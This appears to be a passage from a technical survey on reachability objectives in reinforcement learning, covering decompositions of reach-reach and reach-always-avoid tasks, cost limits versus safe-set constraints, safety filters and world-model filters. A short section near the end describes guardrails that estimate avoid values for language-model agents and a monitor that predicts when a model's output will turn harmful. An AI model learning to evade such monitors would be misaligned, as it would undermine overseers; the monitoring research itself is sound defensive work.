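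The impossibility result does not rule out a PAC algorithm that is given more information about the environment. Perez and colleagues supply the recurrence time, T. Under any fixed memoryless policy, the agent eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. With probability at least 1 − ε, it visits every state in such a group twice within T steps. A run of T steps therefore nearly always shows what the agent will do forever, much as a bound on the hitting time would. Their algorithm treats any action it has not yet tried often enough as leading to success, so it keeps exploring until it has good estimates. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with T and the other inputs.

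T can be enormous. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T for a designer who knows only the smallest positive transition probability. For 10 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps. The true T may be far smaller, but the designer would need another way to know that.

Palasamudram and colleagues guess the missing number instead. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that the smallest positive transition probability is at least 2^(−k), and it also sets both ε and δ to 2^(−k). Three things then happen as k grows:

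1. The guess eventually falls below the true smallest probability, and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee.
2. ε eventually falls below the gap between the best memoryless policies and the next best. Any policy within ε of the best is then exactly optimal.
3. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

After some stage, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the user doesn't know when that stage has come. The paper's lower bound on the gap in step 2 is so small that, with 10 states, 2 actions and transition probabilities in tenths, it guarantees optimal policies only from about stage 193. In tests on nine standard benchmarks, the policy settled at a median of stage 2. On one benchmark, the upper and lower bounds on the policy's value began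 to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had a good policy long before the bounds could confirm it.

Chang and Bansal prove convergence without estimating transition probabilities, for environments in which the agent can't put off the end of a run for ever. Their proof uses the hitting time in place of a discount factor. Let T_s now be the longest expected time, under any policy, before a run from s ends in success or failure. If we divide the error in each state by T_s, each exact update multiplies the largest scaled error by at most 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the largest T_s. If T_max is 100 steps, the factor is 0.99, the same as for discounting with γ = 0.99, but the values are still the true probabilities of success. The algorithm doesn't need T_max, but we can't predict how long learning will take without it.

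On the same nine benchmarks, Chang and Bansal's better version always estimated the starting state's value to within 0.01, while the staged algorithm did so on only two within 36 hours. However, the comparison measures errors in the estimated value, and the staged algorithm's policies can be optimal well before its value estimates are accurate. Both methods assume finitely many states. For continuous states and actions, such as a real robot's positions and motor commands, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* lists guarantees for learning LTL objectives as an open problem.

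## Why can the values of sub-tasks not simply be combined?

For any one trajectory, the robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the robustness of A and the robustness of B. But the optimal value of "A and B", its best achievable robustness, can be much lower than the smaller of the optimal values of A and B, because those two values may come from different trajectories.

Sharpless and colleagues give the example of a boat that must deliver supplies to two islands in a wide river. One island is to the west and the other is directly across from it to the east. From far upstream the boat can reach either island, but the current is too strong for it to cross from one to the other. Suppose the islands are 60 metres apart, the boat chooses one of three straight lanes, and it must come within 10 metres of an island to deliver. For each island, the reward is 10 minus the boat's distance from it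 in metres:

| Lane | Best reward, west island | Best reward, east island | Score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| Middle | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| East | −50 | 10 | −50 |

The reach value is 10 for each island, so the smaller of the two is also 10, even though the boat cannot deliver to both. The best achievable score for the two islands together is −20, which the boat gets by taking the middle lane and delivering to neither. A designer who would settle for one delivery therefore needs a different objective.

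In general,

max over trajectories of min{A, B} ≤ min{ max over trajectories of A, max over trajectories of B }.

The left-hand side requires one trajectory to achieve both sub-tasks, while the right-hand side allows a different trajectory for each. The right-hand side is still an upper bound, so if it is negative, the combined task is impossible. For "A or B", the best score equals the larger of the two sub-tasks' best scores.

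The gap also appears when one of the sub-tasks is to avoid something. In another example from Sharpless and colleagues, a batter wants to break a piñata that a friend is holding. From some positions, the batter can hit the piñata or can avoid ever hitting the friend, but can't do both.

### Why the agent needs memory

Suppose an agent starts at a junction with a goal on either side, and can return to the junction from each goal. It can easily visit both goals, but a memoryless policy turns the same way at every visit to the junction, so it reaches only one. (Flipping a coin at the junction would eventually lead to both, but only because the agent can return, and with no limit on how long it takes.)

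Sharpless and colleagues therefore add two numbers, y and z, to the state. For the reach-reach task, which has a reward r1 for the first goal and r2 for the second, y is the largest r1 so far and z is the largest r2 so far. For the reach-always-avoid task, y is the largest r so far and z is the smallest q so far.

For each task, a single policy that depends only on (s, y, z) provably attains, from every starting state, the best score that any sequence of actions can obtain from that state. Remembering more of the past therefore could not raise the score.

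### Two goals become one reach problem

Let V1 and V2 be the reach values of r1 and r2. Sharpless and colleagues define a new reward,

r_both(s) = max{ min{ r1(s), V2(s) }, min{ r2(s), V1(s) } }.

The first term is the score the agent can get by counting r1 at s and then pursuing r2 from there. The second term is the same with r1 and r2 swapped. Their theorem is that the best reach-reach score from s, V_RR(s), equals the largest r_both the agent can reach from s. V_RR therefore satisfies the ordinary reach equation with r_both as the reward, and computing it needs no memory.

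The proof splits the trajectory at the moment when the agent finishes with the first goal.

1. *V_RR is at least as large as any reachable r_both.* Suppose the agent can reach a state x where r_both(x) = min{ r1(x), V2(x) }. It can go to x and then follow the best plan for r2. The whole trajectory has a largest r1 of at least r1(x) and a largest r2 of at least V2(x), so it scores at least r_both(x). The other case is the same with the goals exchanged.
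2. *V_RR is no larger than the best reachable r_both.* Take the best reach-reach trajectory, and suppose it meets its largest r1 no later than its largest r2. Let x be the state where it meets its largest r1. The largest r2 still lies ahead or is in x itself, so V2(x) is at least that large. Hence r_both(x) is at least the score of the trajectory. Again, the other case is the same.

In the following example, a robot starts in a hall with three doors. It can come back from the left room, but not from the right room or the cellar.

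| State | Next states | r1 | r2 | V1 | V2 | r_both | V_RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hall | left room, right room, cellar | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| left room | hall | 5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| right room | none (absorbing) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| cellar | none (absorbing) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the hall, the smaller of V1 and V2 is 6, but the best score for both goals is 5. The reward of 8 in the cellar raises V1, but a robot that collects it can never reach the right room. r_both reflects this because V2 is 0 in the cellar.

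### Where the hitting-time proof comes in

The splitting argument is about plans, not policies. To get a policy, Sharpless and colleagues use the theorem proved earlier by induction on hitting time, and they use it three times. It gives a memoryless policy π1 that attains V1 from every state, a policy π2 that attains V2 from every state, and a policy π_both that reaches the best r_both from every state. (The theorem covers any reward function on the states, so r_both is allowed.)

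Each policy must be optimal from every state, not only from the original starting state, because the agent switches from π_both to π1 or π2 in whatever state it has reached.

In state s with memory y and z, the agent acts as follows:

- If y and z are both below V_RR(s), it follows π_both.
- Otherwise it pursues the reward that is behind, following π1 if y ≤ z and π2 if y > z.

In the hall, y and z start at 0, which is below 5, so the robot follows π_both into the left room. Now y is 5, which equals V_RR there, and z is still 0. The robot switches to π2, returns to the hall and enters the right room, where z becomes 6. Its score is 5. It leaves the hall through a different door on each visit, which no memoryless policy can do.

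The agent may switch earlier than planned under π_both, but this does not make the result worse. Let v be the value of V_RR at the start, and suppose the agent switches in state x. Had it continued with π_both, it would have reached a state x′ (possibly x itself) with r_both(x′) = v. In x′, one reward is at least v and the agent can still get the other to at least v. Since x′ is reachable from x, the agent can also get whichever reward is behind to at least v from x.

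An agent that always follows this rule could use less memory, since it would only need to remember which of the three policies it is using. The running maxima also let it recover from a past it did not choose, such as an hour under a different controller.

### Reaching a goal and staying safe afterwards

For the reach-always-avoid task, let V_A be the avoid value of q, and define

r_safe(s) = min{ r(s), V_A(s) }.

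The reward r_safe caps r in state s at the level of safety that the agent can maintain from then on. Sharpless and colleagues prove that the best reach-always-avoid score equals the best reach-avoid score with r_safe in place of r, so it satisfies the earlier reach-avoid equation with the same substitution.

The proof splits the trajectory at the time t when r is largest. The smallest q over the trajectory is the smaller of the smallest q up to time t and the smallest q from t onwards. The latter is at most V_A(s_t), so the score is at most the smallest of r(s_t), V_A(s_t) and q up to time t. This bound is the reach-avoid score for stopping at t with the reward r_safe. Conversely, an agent that has reached s_t can then follow an optimal avoid policy, which keeps q at or above V_A(s_t) forever.

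In this decomposition, the avoid policy comes from the lemma that every greedy policy is optimal for avoidance, and the reach-avoid policy comes from the construction that settles states in decreasing order of value, so the hitting-time proof is not used.

Sharpless and colleagues illustrate the need for memory with a robot that must never enter a fire and should preferably not drive over a traffic cone. The table below gives numbers for a similar case with an added bait, which has a high reward but leads directly into the fire. The last column is the reach-always-avoid value.

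| State | Next states | r | q | V_A | r_safe | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| junction | cone, lounge, bait | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| cone | target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| target | junction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| lounge | none (absorbing) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| bait | fire | 9 | 5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| fire | none (absorbing) | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

At the junction, the reach value is 9 and the avoid value is 5, so combining them would give 5. The ordinary reach-avoid value is also 5, but a robot that pursues it takes the bait and burns. The true value is 1, which the robot gets by driving over the cone to the target.

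Let π_safe be the optimal policy for the reach-avoid problem with r_safe. At every step, the switching policy of Sharpless and colleagues follows π_safe unless doing so would lower min{y, z, V_A(s)}, the score the agent can guarantee by only avoiding hazards from now on. In that case, the agent takes a greedy avoiding action instead.

A robot that starts at the junction has y = 0, so it can guarantee only 0. Driving over the cone doesn't lower this guarantee, and reaching the target raises it to 1. A robot that starts on the target can guarantee 3. When it reaches the junction, π_safe would take it over the cone and lower the guarantee to 1, so it goes to the lounge instead and scores 3. So the right move at the junction depends on whether the robot has already been on the target.

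Memory is needed less here than in the reach-reach task, because for each starting state some memoryless policy is optimal. Let v be the value of the starting state, and call a state sound if the agent can keep q at or above v for ever from it. The agent takes the shortest route through sound states to a sound state with a reward of at least v. Once there, or wherever no such route exists, it takes any action that leads to a sound state. This policy uses only the current state and achieves v. The agent needs memory only because one policy has to be optimal from starting states with different values, such as the junction and the target.

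Discounting can cause errors when one value function is used in the reward of another. In the earlier example of a car four steps from an unavoidable crash, the discounted avoid value was 0.249 instead of −1. If the goal is at that point and has a reward of 1, r_safe has the same error, and the car appears able to reach the goal and stay safe. Hsu and colleagues' guarantee that discounted reach-avoid values never overestimate success does not rule this out, because it assumes that the reward is correct.

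### An opponent can choose the order

The proofs above rely on the agent choosing the whole trajectory. With an opponent, the value includes an infimum over the opponent's strategies, and we can't freely move a maximum or minimum past it. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) proves that both decompositions still hold with an opponent in continuous time with a final time T.

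They also show that a similar decomposition fails when there is an opponent. Without one, V_RR is the larger of two values, one for reaching goal 1 and then goal 2, and one for the reverse order. This is the rule for "or", since the agent picks the better order. Suppose a point starts at 0 on a line and a disturbance moves it at up to speed 1 in either direction. Between times 1 and 2, goal 1 covers the left side of the line and goal 2 covers the right. After time 2, the goals swap sides. They overlap in the middle in both periods.

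If the disturbance pushes left throughout, the point visits goal 1 and then goal 2, and if it pushes right throughout, the point visits goal 2 first. The disturbance can therefore prevent either order, so neither ordered task has a positive value. But the point visits both goals whatever the disturbance does, so V_RR is positive.

The decomposition through r_both gives the correct sign because it doesn't fix the order of the goals in advance. The value of r_both is positive at whichever goal the point reaches first, since the disturbance can no longer stop the point from visiting the other goal.

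Hirsch and colleagues prove this in general by joining strategies for the opponent. The opponent first plays a nearly optimal strategy against the single reach problem. When r1 ≥ V2 or r2 ≥ V1 first holds, it switches to a nearly optimal strategy against the remaining goal. The joined strategy is still non-anticipative, because when it switches depends only on the trajectory so far.

Random dynamics are harder to handle. If both rewards are 0 or 1 and V1 and V2 are probabilities of success, the reach-reach decomposition still gives the correct probability when we average over the next state, because when the agent reaches its first goal, r_both is exactly its chance of reaching the other. With graded rewards, however, averaging does not commute with maxima and minima, and Sharpless and colleagues leave guarantees for random dynamics to future work.

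### Drug doses

Hirsch and colleagues apply both results to simulated drug treatment. In their first model, a drug enters the blood, moves to the kidneys and leaves the body from there. The patient's total exposure, meaning the concentration in the blood added up over time, must reach a therapeutic threshold, while the concentration in the kidneys must always stay below a toxic level. A disturbance represents uncertainty about how fast the drug moves and leaves.

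The controller based on the reach-avoid value gives the drug quickly and reaches the therapeutic threshold in time. Even if treatment stops at that point, the drug still in the blood moves to the kidneys and pushes them over the toxic limit. The reach-always-avoid controller reaches the threshold without ever exceeding the limit.

In the second model, a cell has to reach a high concentration of each of two proteins, though not necessarily at the same time, and the proteins inactivate each other by binding together. Trying to raise both at once fails, but the reach-reach controller succeeds by staggering their production. Both models assume continuous dosing, which a doctor would still have to convert into a practical schedule, such as two pills a day.

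For the first model, Hirsch and colleagues switch from the reach-always-avoid controller to the avoid controller as soon as r ≥ V_A. This suits the problem because total exposure never falls, so the agent can't lose what it has gained. In other problems the rule can fail even with exact values. The robot that starts on the target has r = 3 and V_A = 5, so it would not switch. At the junction it would drive over the cone and score 1 instead of 3. The rule of Sharpless and colleagues avoids this mistake because it records that the robot has already been on the target.

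### Larger formulas

So and colleagues extend the approach to longer instructions, building on an earlier 2026 result that breaks the value of a formula into a graph of simpler values. Their central step is a proof about formulas of the form "B until φ", where B is a plain condition and φ may itself refer to the future. They show that replacing φ with its own optimal value, treated as a reward on states, does not change the optimal value of the whole formula.

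Both decompositions above follow from this step. We can rewrite "eventually A and always B" as "B until (A and always B)". Replacing the bracketed part with its value gives min{ r, V_A }, which is r_safe. Similarly, "eventually A and eventually B" means "eventually (A and eventually B), or eventually (B and eventually A)". Replacing each bracketed part with its value and taking the larger of the two values gives r_both.

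The class of formulas they can handle includes:

- plain conditions, and "always B" for a plain condition B;
- "next φ", "B until φ", and "B and φ", where φ is any formula in the class;
- "φ or ψ" for any two formulas in the class;
- "always" applied to one or more "until" formulas joined by "and", if these contain only plain conditions.

The last kind covers patrols, such as visiting two charging stations repeatedly. The class has no general rule for "and", so a designer must first rewrite a formula such as "eventually A and eventually B" in one of the permitted forms.

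So and colleagues also replace the memory, because they consider running maxima and minima difficult to extend to complicated formulas, especially patrols. They instead generalise the hitting time to the optimal witness time, the earliest moment at which an optimal trajectory can secure its score for an "until" formula. The agent follows a policy with this deadline, then switches to the policy for the rest of the formula. They prove that the combined policy is optimal after any history, for deterministic worlds without an opponent in which each condition's score takes finitely many values.

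It is not known which of these rules still hold when there is an opponent. The rule for "or" fails, as the example with the two orders shows. A handover at a fixed time still works, because it can use the terminal function from the generalised reach-avoid task of Hirsch and colleagues.

### What the decompositions cost

A reach-always-avoid problem requires two value functions, and a reach-reach problem requires three. In the learning algorithm of Sharpless and colleagues, each extra value function requires training another pair of neural networks. For longer formulas, the number of value functions depends on the formula's structure. For example, if a robot has to visit n rooms in a fixed order, it is enough to solve n reach problems, starting with the last room and working backwards.

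If the order is free, we can split the trajectory at the first room it finishes with, as before. For a set S of rooms still to visit, the value V_S is the reach value of the reward

max over i in S of min{ r_i(s), V_(S without i)(s) }.

This requires one value function for every non-empty set of rooms, which means 2^n − 1 functions for n rooms. Three rooms need 7 and ten need 1,023. The automaton in the previous section needed 1,024 modes for ten rooms, so the decomposition preserves the margin, but the number of value functions still grows exponentially.

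No exact method is likely to be fast in every case. Suppose each goal can consist of several places, and the robot succeeds if it visits at least one place from every goal. Even on a known map without loops, deciding whether it can succeed is NP-hard, because such a map can encode any Boolean satisfiability problem. In these problems, each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, such as "x is true or y is false". The map has a fork for each variable, with one branch for "true" and one for "false". Each branch passes through one place for every clause that this choice satisfies, and the places for one clause together form one goal. The robot can visit every goal exactly when some choice of values satisfies every clause, so a fast method for the robot would also solve all these problems quickly.

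## What does a reachability constraint give that a limit on average cost does not?

Engineers rarely want an agent that only stays safe. They want one that earns an ordinary reward, such as a point for each parcel delivered, and also keeps out of the hazard. Safe reinforcement learning usually expresses this as a constrained Markov decision process. The agent pays a cost c of 1 for each step it spends in the hazard and 0 for every other step, and the designer looks for the policy that solves

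maximise the expected value of Σ γ^t r(s_t), subject to: the expected value of Σ γ^t c(s_t) is at most η.

The designer chooses the limit η in advance. Both expectations average over the starting states as well as over chance.

### How a multiplier enforces the limit

Most algorithms for this problem train the agent on a single number, the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the limit η and lowers it when the average cost is below η.

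Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that earns 10 but ends in a crash, or a safe detour that earns 5. There is no discounting, and the cost limit η is 0.1. While the multiplier λ is below 5, the robot prefers the shortcut, whose cost of 1 is over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ is above 5, the robot prefers the detour, whose cost is 0, so λ falls. The multiplier hovers around 5, where the two routes tie.

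The best policy under this limit takes the shortcut with probability 0.1 and earns 5.5 on average, compared with 5 for always taking the detour. It therefore crashes in one run out of ten, although a safe route is always available.

### What a limit of 0.1 permits

Discounting makes the limit even weaker. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 230 has a discounted cost of 0.99^230, or about 0.099, so a policy that is certain to crash once at that step also meets the limit. A robot that acts twenty times a second reaches step 230 in less than twelve seconds.

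A limit on average cost also averages over starting states, so a policy can satisfy it while crashing at once from a tenth of them and never from the others, even if it could have avoided every one of those crashes. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an expected cost spreads the danger of one moment over the whole trajectory. A car, for example, has to keep a safe distance from other cars at every moment, and a good average distance doesn't ensure that.

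In theory, setting η to 0 fixes this by making the cost limit equivalent to a reachability constraint. Costs are never negative, so their average is 0 only if the agent has no chance of ever entering the hazard. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) proves that this condition is exact.

A reachability constraint uses the avoid value, whose sign identifies the states where a crash is inevitable. This value comes from a graded function q, which can fall well before the agent reaches the hazard and so give a learning algorithm early warning. A limit on average cost provides neither kind of information. The cost stays at 0 until the agent is in the hazard. If a crash is inevitable from even one starting state, no policy meets a zero limit, so the multiplier keeps rising and the reward stops mattering in all states. When Ganai and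 colleagues ran a standard Lagrangian method with a zero limit, it caused few violations but earned almost no reward.

### When an average is the right limit

Some costs add up, such as the electricity a delivery company pays for. The company cares about total consumption over many trips, so one expensive trip does no harm if the others are cheap. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods with stricter limits than one on average cost, one of which constrains the cost of the worst runs. Such limits work well when only a few states are costly. When every step had a cost, the agents became so cautious that they seldom reached the goal, and methods that limit the expected cost did much better.

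A limit on average cost is also suitable when no policy can remove the risk. If every policy has at least a 1% chance of crashing, no policy satisfies a constraint that forbids crashes. If a crash ends the run and there is no discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of a crash, so η limits that probability.

Yu and colleagues point out that a designer who wants a cap on every run can turn a budget into a reachability constraint. The state then includes the remaining budget, and q equals that amount. An average limit of 10 units of energy allows one run to use 20 if another uses none, but a cap of 10 on every run does not.

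### The safe set as a constraint

We again assume a deterministic world with finitely many states. The reachability constraint requires q to stay positive for the whole run from every starting state where this is possible. These states form the safe set, where the avoid value is positive. We call all other states doomed.

The safe set is the largest set in which an agent can keep itself safe. To prove this, let K be any set of states outside the hazard such that each state in K has an action that keeps the agent in K. An agent that starts in K and always takes such an action never enters the hazard, so every state in K belongs to the safe set. The safe set has the same property as K, because the agent can always keep its avoid value from falling.

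Suppose a car drives towards a wall. At each step it can lower its speed by 1 metre per step, hold it or raise it by 1, and it then moves forward at the new speed. From a speed of 4, braking as hard as possible takes it another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres, so it needs more than 6 metres to stop in time. The table shows where each action leads when the car's speed is 4:

| Distance to wall (m) | Brake to 3 | Hold 4 | Speed up to 5 |
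|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | safe | safe | safe |
| 11 | safe | safe | doomed |
| 7 | safe | doomed | doomed |
| 6 | doomed | doomed | doomed |

A speed limit of 1 metre per step would also prevent a crash. The states it allows form a set K like the one in the proof, but K is only a small part of the safe set, and the car would have to move slowly even when the wall was a kilometre away.

An action is permitted if it leads to a safe state. An agent that takes only permitted actions stays safe forever, while any other action makes a later crash certain. The constrained problem is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning with the other actions removed, and the standard theory provides one deterministic, memoryless policy that earns the largest discounted reward of all safe policies. The robot with the shortcut always takes the detour and earns 5.

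### Learning the reward and the constraint together

This reduction assumes that the agent knows the safe set, but the agent usually has to learn it while learning to earn the reward. Yu and colleagues instead train a neural network to compute a separate multiplier, λ(s), for each state. In a safe state, the policy can satisfy the constraint, so λ(s) settles at a finite value. If no policy can satisfy the constraint from a state, λ(s) rises to a preset ceiling. The reward then has little effect there, and the agent keeps its worst constraint violation as small as possible. The multipliers therefore separate safe states from unsafe ones, so nobody has to supply the safe set.

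Their method learns the avoid value of the current policy rather than the best value any policy could achieve. A policy that always maximises the avoid value keeps as far from the hazard as it can, even when there is no danger, so the car in the table would brake at every distance. If the current policy's value only needs to have the right sign, the agent can approach the hazard as long as it stays out of it.

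In Yu and colleagues' main test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended beyond a permitted band of heights. The trained policy never left the band and followed the circle closely within it. A rival method used a hand-designed safety function that classified all vertical motion as dangerous, so its quadrotor only flew sideways. Yu and colleagues' method assumes a deterministic world and aims for safety only once training has converged. Early in training, it causes extra violations because it explores the edge of the safe set.

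A further weakness is that minimising the largest violation can give an agent already in a hazard no reason to leave. Suppose the agent is 3 units deep and could leave in one step. Its largest violation from that state onwards is 3 whether it leaves or stays where it is. Ganai and colleagues therefore minimise the discounted sum of violations in doomed states. At γ = 0.99, that sum is 3 if the agent leaves at once and 300 if it stays for ever. They prove that, in a deterministic world with γ close enough to 1, their optimal policy returns to the safe set whenever a return is possible.

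Their algorithm, RESPO, also accounts for randomness. It estimates the probability p(s) that the agent will ever enter the hazard, then gives a weight of 1 − p(s) to earning reward without violations and a weight of p(s) to keeping violations low. In a simulated task where a robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations.

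But RESPO discounts this estimate, so it understates distant dangers, as the discounted avoid value does. At γ = 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a crash in 230 steps counts as roughly 90% safe.

So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the roles. Reaching the goal safely becomes the constraint, and the objective is to do it at the lowest total cost, for example with the least energy. Their algorithm, RC-PPO, works as follows:

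1. It adds two numbers to the state: a flag that records whether the agent has ever entered the hazard, and a budget z that falls by the cost of each action.
2. It defines a new goal, which is to be in the original goal with a clean flag and z at or above 0. The whole task is now a single reach problem.
3. It trains one policy for a wide range of starting budgets.
4. For each starting state, it searches for the smallest budget from which the agent can still reach the new goal. This budget is the minimum cost.

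The usual alternative is to give a reward for reaching the goal and subtract the cost. With discounting, a reward large enough to make the agent set out also makes it hurry. If the reward is 1,000 and γ is 0.99, arriving one step later loses up to 10, so the agent may use nearly 10 units of energy to save a step. RC-PPO does not trade energy against arrival time in this way. In a task that required swinging a pendulum upright, it built up momentum slowly and used far less energy. Across the benchmarks, it reached the goal about as often as the best existing methods, at up to 57% lower cost. When So, Ge and Fan tried a wide range of weights for the usual alternative, none of them matched RC-PPO.

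RC-PPO assumes deterministic dynamics, and it can give two failing policies the same value even if only one enters the hazard. Pan and colleagues extend the approach to random dynamics by requiring a minimum probability of success. They derive a discounted value that never exceeds this probability but can be far below it. At γ = 0.99, an agent that always succeeds after 100 steps gets a lower bound of only 0.37. They therefore divide the value by the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. The result is closer to the true probability but is no longer a guaranteed bound. With equal training, their agents reached the goal in 78% of runs on one navigation task, compared with 62% for RC-PPO.

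### Filters that override a policy

A safety filter can also enforce the constraint without including it in training. The filter checks each action proposed by any given policy and replaces it only if it would lead out of the safe set. The replacement action comes from a policy that maximises the avoid value. If the given policy proposes that the car in the table hold its speed of 4, the filter allows this at 11 metres but brakes at 7 metres.

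A filter that uses the exact avoid value blocks only actions that would make a crash certain, so no filter that guarantees safety could intervene less. A learned value can have errors, so designers usually add a margin by blocking actions whose value is below some small positive number. A later section covers errors that exceed this margin.

The same filter can protect many policies, including ones that other people trained. But it uses no information about the task. If the only route to the goal leads through the hazard, the filter keeps turning the agent back, and the agent has to find something else to do on its own.

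### Avoid values from camera images

A filter needs a state, a transition function and q, which are all hard to write down for a robot arm holding an open bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn all three from data in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. A world model, a neural network trained on recordings of the robot, compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. A second network learns q from images that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The algorithm then solves the discounted avoid equation of Fisac and colleagues inside the world model's predictions, so it needs no further accidents in the real world.

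They first tested this on a simulated car, where they could compute the true safe set. They trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving. Its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, so the algorithm restarted them from a real image after 25 steps. The monitor scored 0.984 on the F1 measure, which combines missed dangers and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In a simulation of an arm moving among objects that could topple, the filter cut safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. On a real arm, the filter corrected a human operator who pulled the bag up in a way that would have spilled the sweets.

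### Avoid values for language-model agents

Most guardrails for language models check whether text is acceptable and refuse if it isn't. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that this fails for models that act in the world. A model that refuses to steer a moving car can cause a crash. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to estimate the avoid value from a written description of the scene and to propose a safe action when the value is too low. During training, q came from the outcome in a simulator, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, not from the wording of the model's output.

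In a simulated driving task, this guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove by itself, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training, and 85.2% for a version of the guardrail that knew the exact state. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its result is weak evidence about current models. In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart under 50 dollars before checkout. The guardrail and the much larger GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the same small model without the guardrail's training succeeded with five.

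A comparison with a standard type of guardrail isolates what the avoid value contributes. Pandya and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the next step would be a collision, which in effect meant learning the sign of q one step ahead. Pairing it with a good recovery policy barely improved the success rate, because by the time it predicted a collision, the car often could no longer avoid one. The guardrail based on the avoid value intervened while recovery was still possible, but it was overconfident, flagging only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy then failed.

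*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies the idea to text written by a language model. The state is the model's internal activity as it writes, and the hazard is the set of harmful responses. A classifier trained on safety data provides q, and the value is the smallest q that will occur if the model keeps writing as usual. This is the avoid value of a fixed policy, so it predicts whether the answer will become harmful without intervention, but not whether an intervention could still prevent it.

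### Who writes down the hazard?

All of these methods protect the agent only from the hazard that q describes. A filter for a car whose q measures the distance to walls will let it drive into a pedestrian, and may steer it into one to avoid a wall. Limits on average cost have the same weakness, since someone has to decide what counts as a cost, but a mistake in q has a greater effect on the agent's behaviour when a filter uses q to override other policies.

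Labelled images can define a hazard without a formula, but the hazard is fixed once training ends. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that accepts, while the robot is running, an image of the situation to avoid. Training treats any image from the world model's data as a possible hazard, so one value function covers them all.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) let the user state the hazard in words. They note that many failures in handling objects, such as putting something heavy on a fragile surface, cannot be expressed as a distance. They also found that adding the warning to the robot's instructions can have little effect on what current robot policies do. Their filter takes both the camera images and the written constraint as input, so the same scene can have different avoid values under different constraints. It reduced violations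 in tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table, and partly carried over to new constraints of a kind similar to those used in training. Training the filter still requires a q for each constraint. Where no formula exists, Tabbara and colleagues suggest asking a vision-language model whether an image shows a violation, but the filter then depends on that model's accuracy.

Even with a correct description of the hazard, a filter can fail if its world model is wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in unfamiliar situations, so that the filter approves an action based on a future that will not happen. Compressing images causes a different problem. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can distinguish only what the compressed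 image retains. If a full cup and an empty one look the same after compression, the filter must either let the robot tip the full cup or forbid it to tip the empty one.

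## How well do agents trained on maxima perform?

The theorems in the earlier sections show which policies exist, but not whether a neural network will find them. The cleanest test would be to train the same algorithm twice, once to maximise the sum of rewards and once to maximise the largest reward, with everything else kept the same. In the published experiments, the two training setups usually differ in other ways too, so any gain may not come from maximising the largest reward.

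### Searching for molecules

Gottipati and colleagues, whose gold-mine grid appeared in the first section, developed their method for drug discovery. PGFS, an earlier system from an overlapping group, builds molecules by simulating chemical reactions. The agent starts from one of about 150,000 building blocks. At each step it picks a reaction and a second ingredient, and the product becomes the new state. A scoring program computes the reward. PGFS learns to maximise the discounted sum of these scores, although only the best molecule matters.

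The new version changes one line. PGFS trains its value estimate towards r + γQ, where Q is the estimate for the next step, and the new version trains it towards max{r, γQ}. The table shows the best score that each method found in 400,000 training steps:

| Score | Best building block | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-likeness | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| Affinity for fat over water (clogP) | 5.51 | 27.22 | 27.60 |
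| Predicted activity, HIV reverse transcriptase | 7.49 | 7.89 | 7.97 |
| Predicted activity, HIV integrase | 6.71 | 7.55 | 7.67 |
| Predicted activity, CCR5 receptor | 8.63 | 9.05 | 9.20 |

Gottipati and colleagues write that training on the maximum did better on all five scores, but the two methods tied on drug-likeness. The best building block already scored 0.948, and neither method improved on it. The gains on the other four scores are small compared with PGFS's gains over the building blocks.

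The clearest difference is in the hundred best molecules for integrase, whose average score rose from 7.16 to 7.51. For reverse transcriptase, both averages were 7.81. The published spreads describe variation among the hundred molecules, not among training runs, so they don't show whether a difference of 0.1 could be due to chance. The method was also sensitive to the discount factor γ, and the best value was different for each score.

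### Why a maximum may be easier to learn

Veviurko and colleagues suggest a reason why the maximum might help. Most algorithms bootstrap, meaning that they correct one of their estimates using another. A target of r + γQ therefore changes whenever Q does, but a target of max{r, γQ} is just the observed reward r when r is at least γQ.

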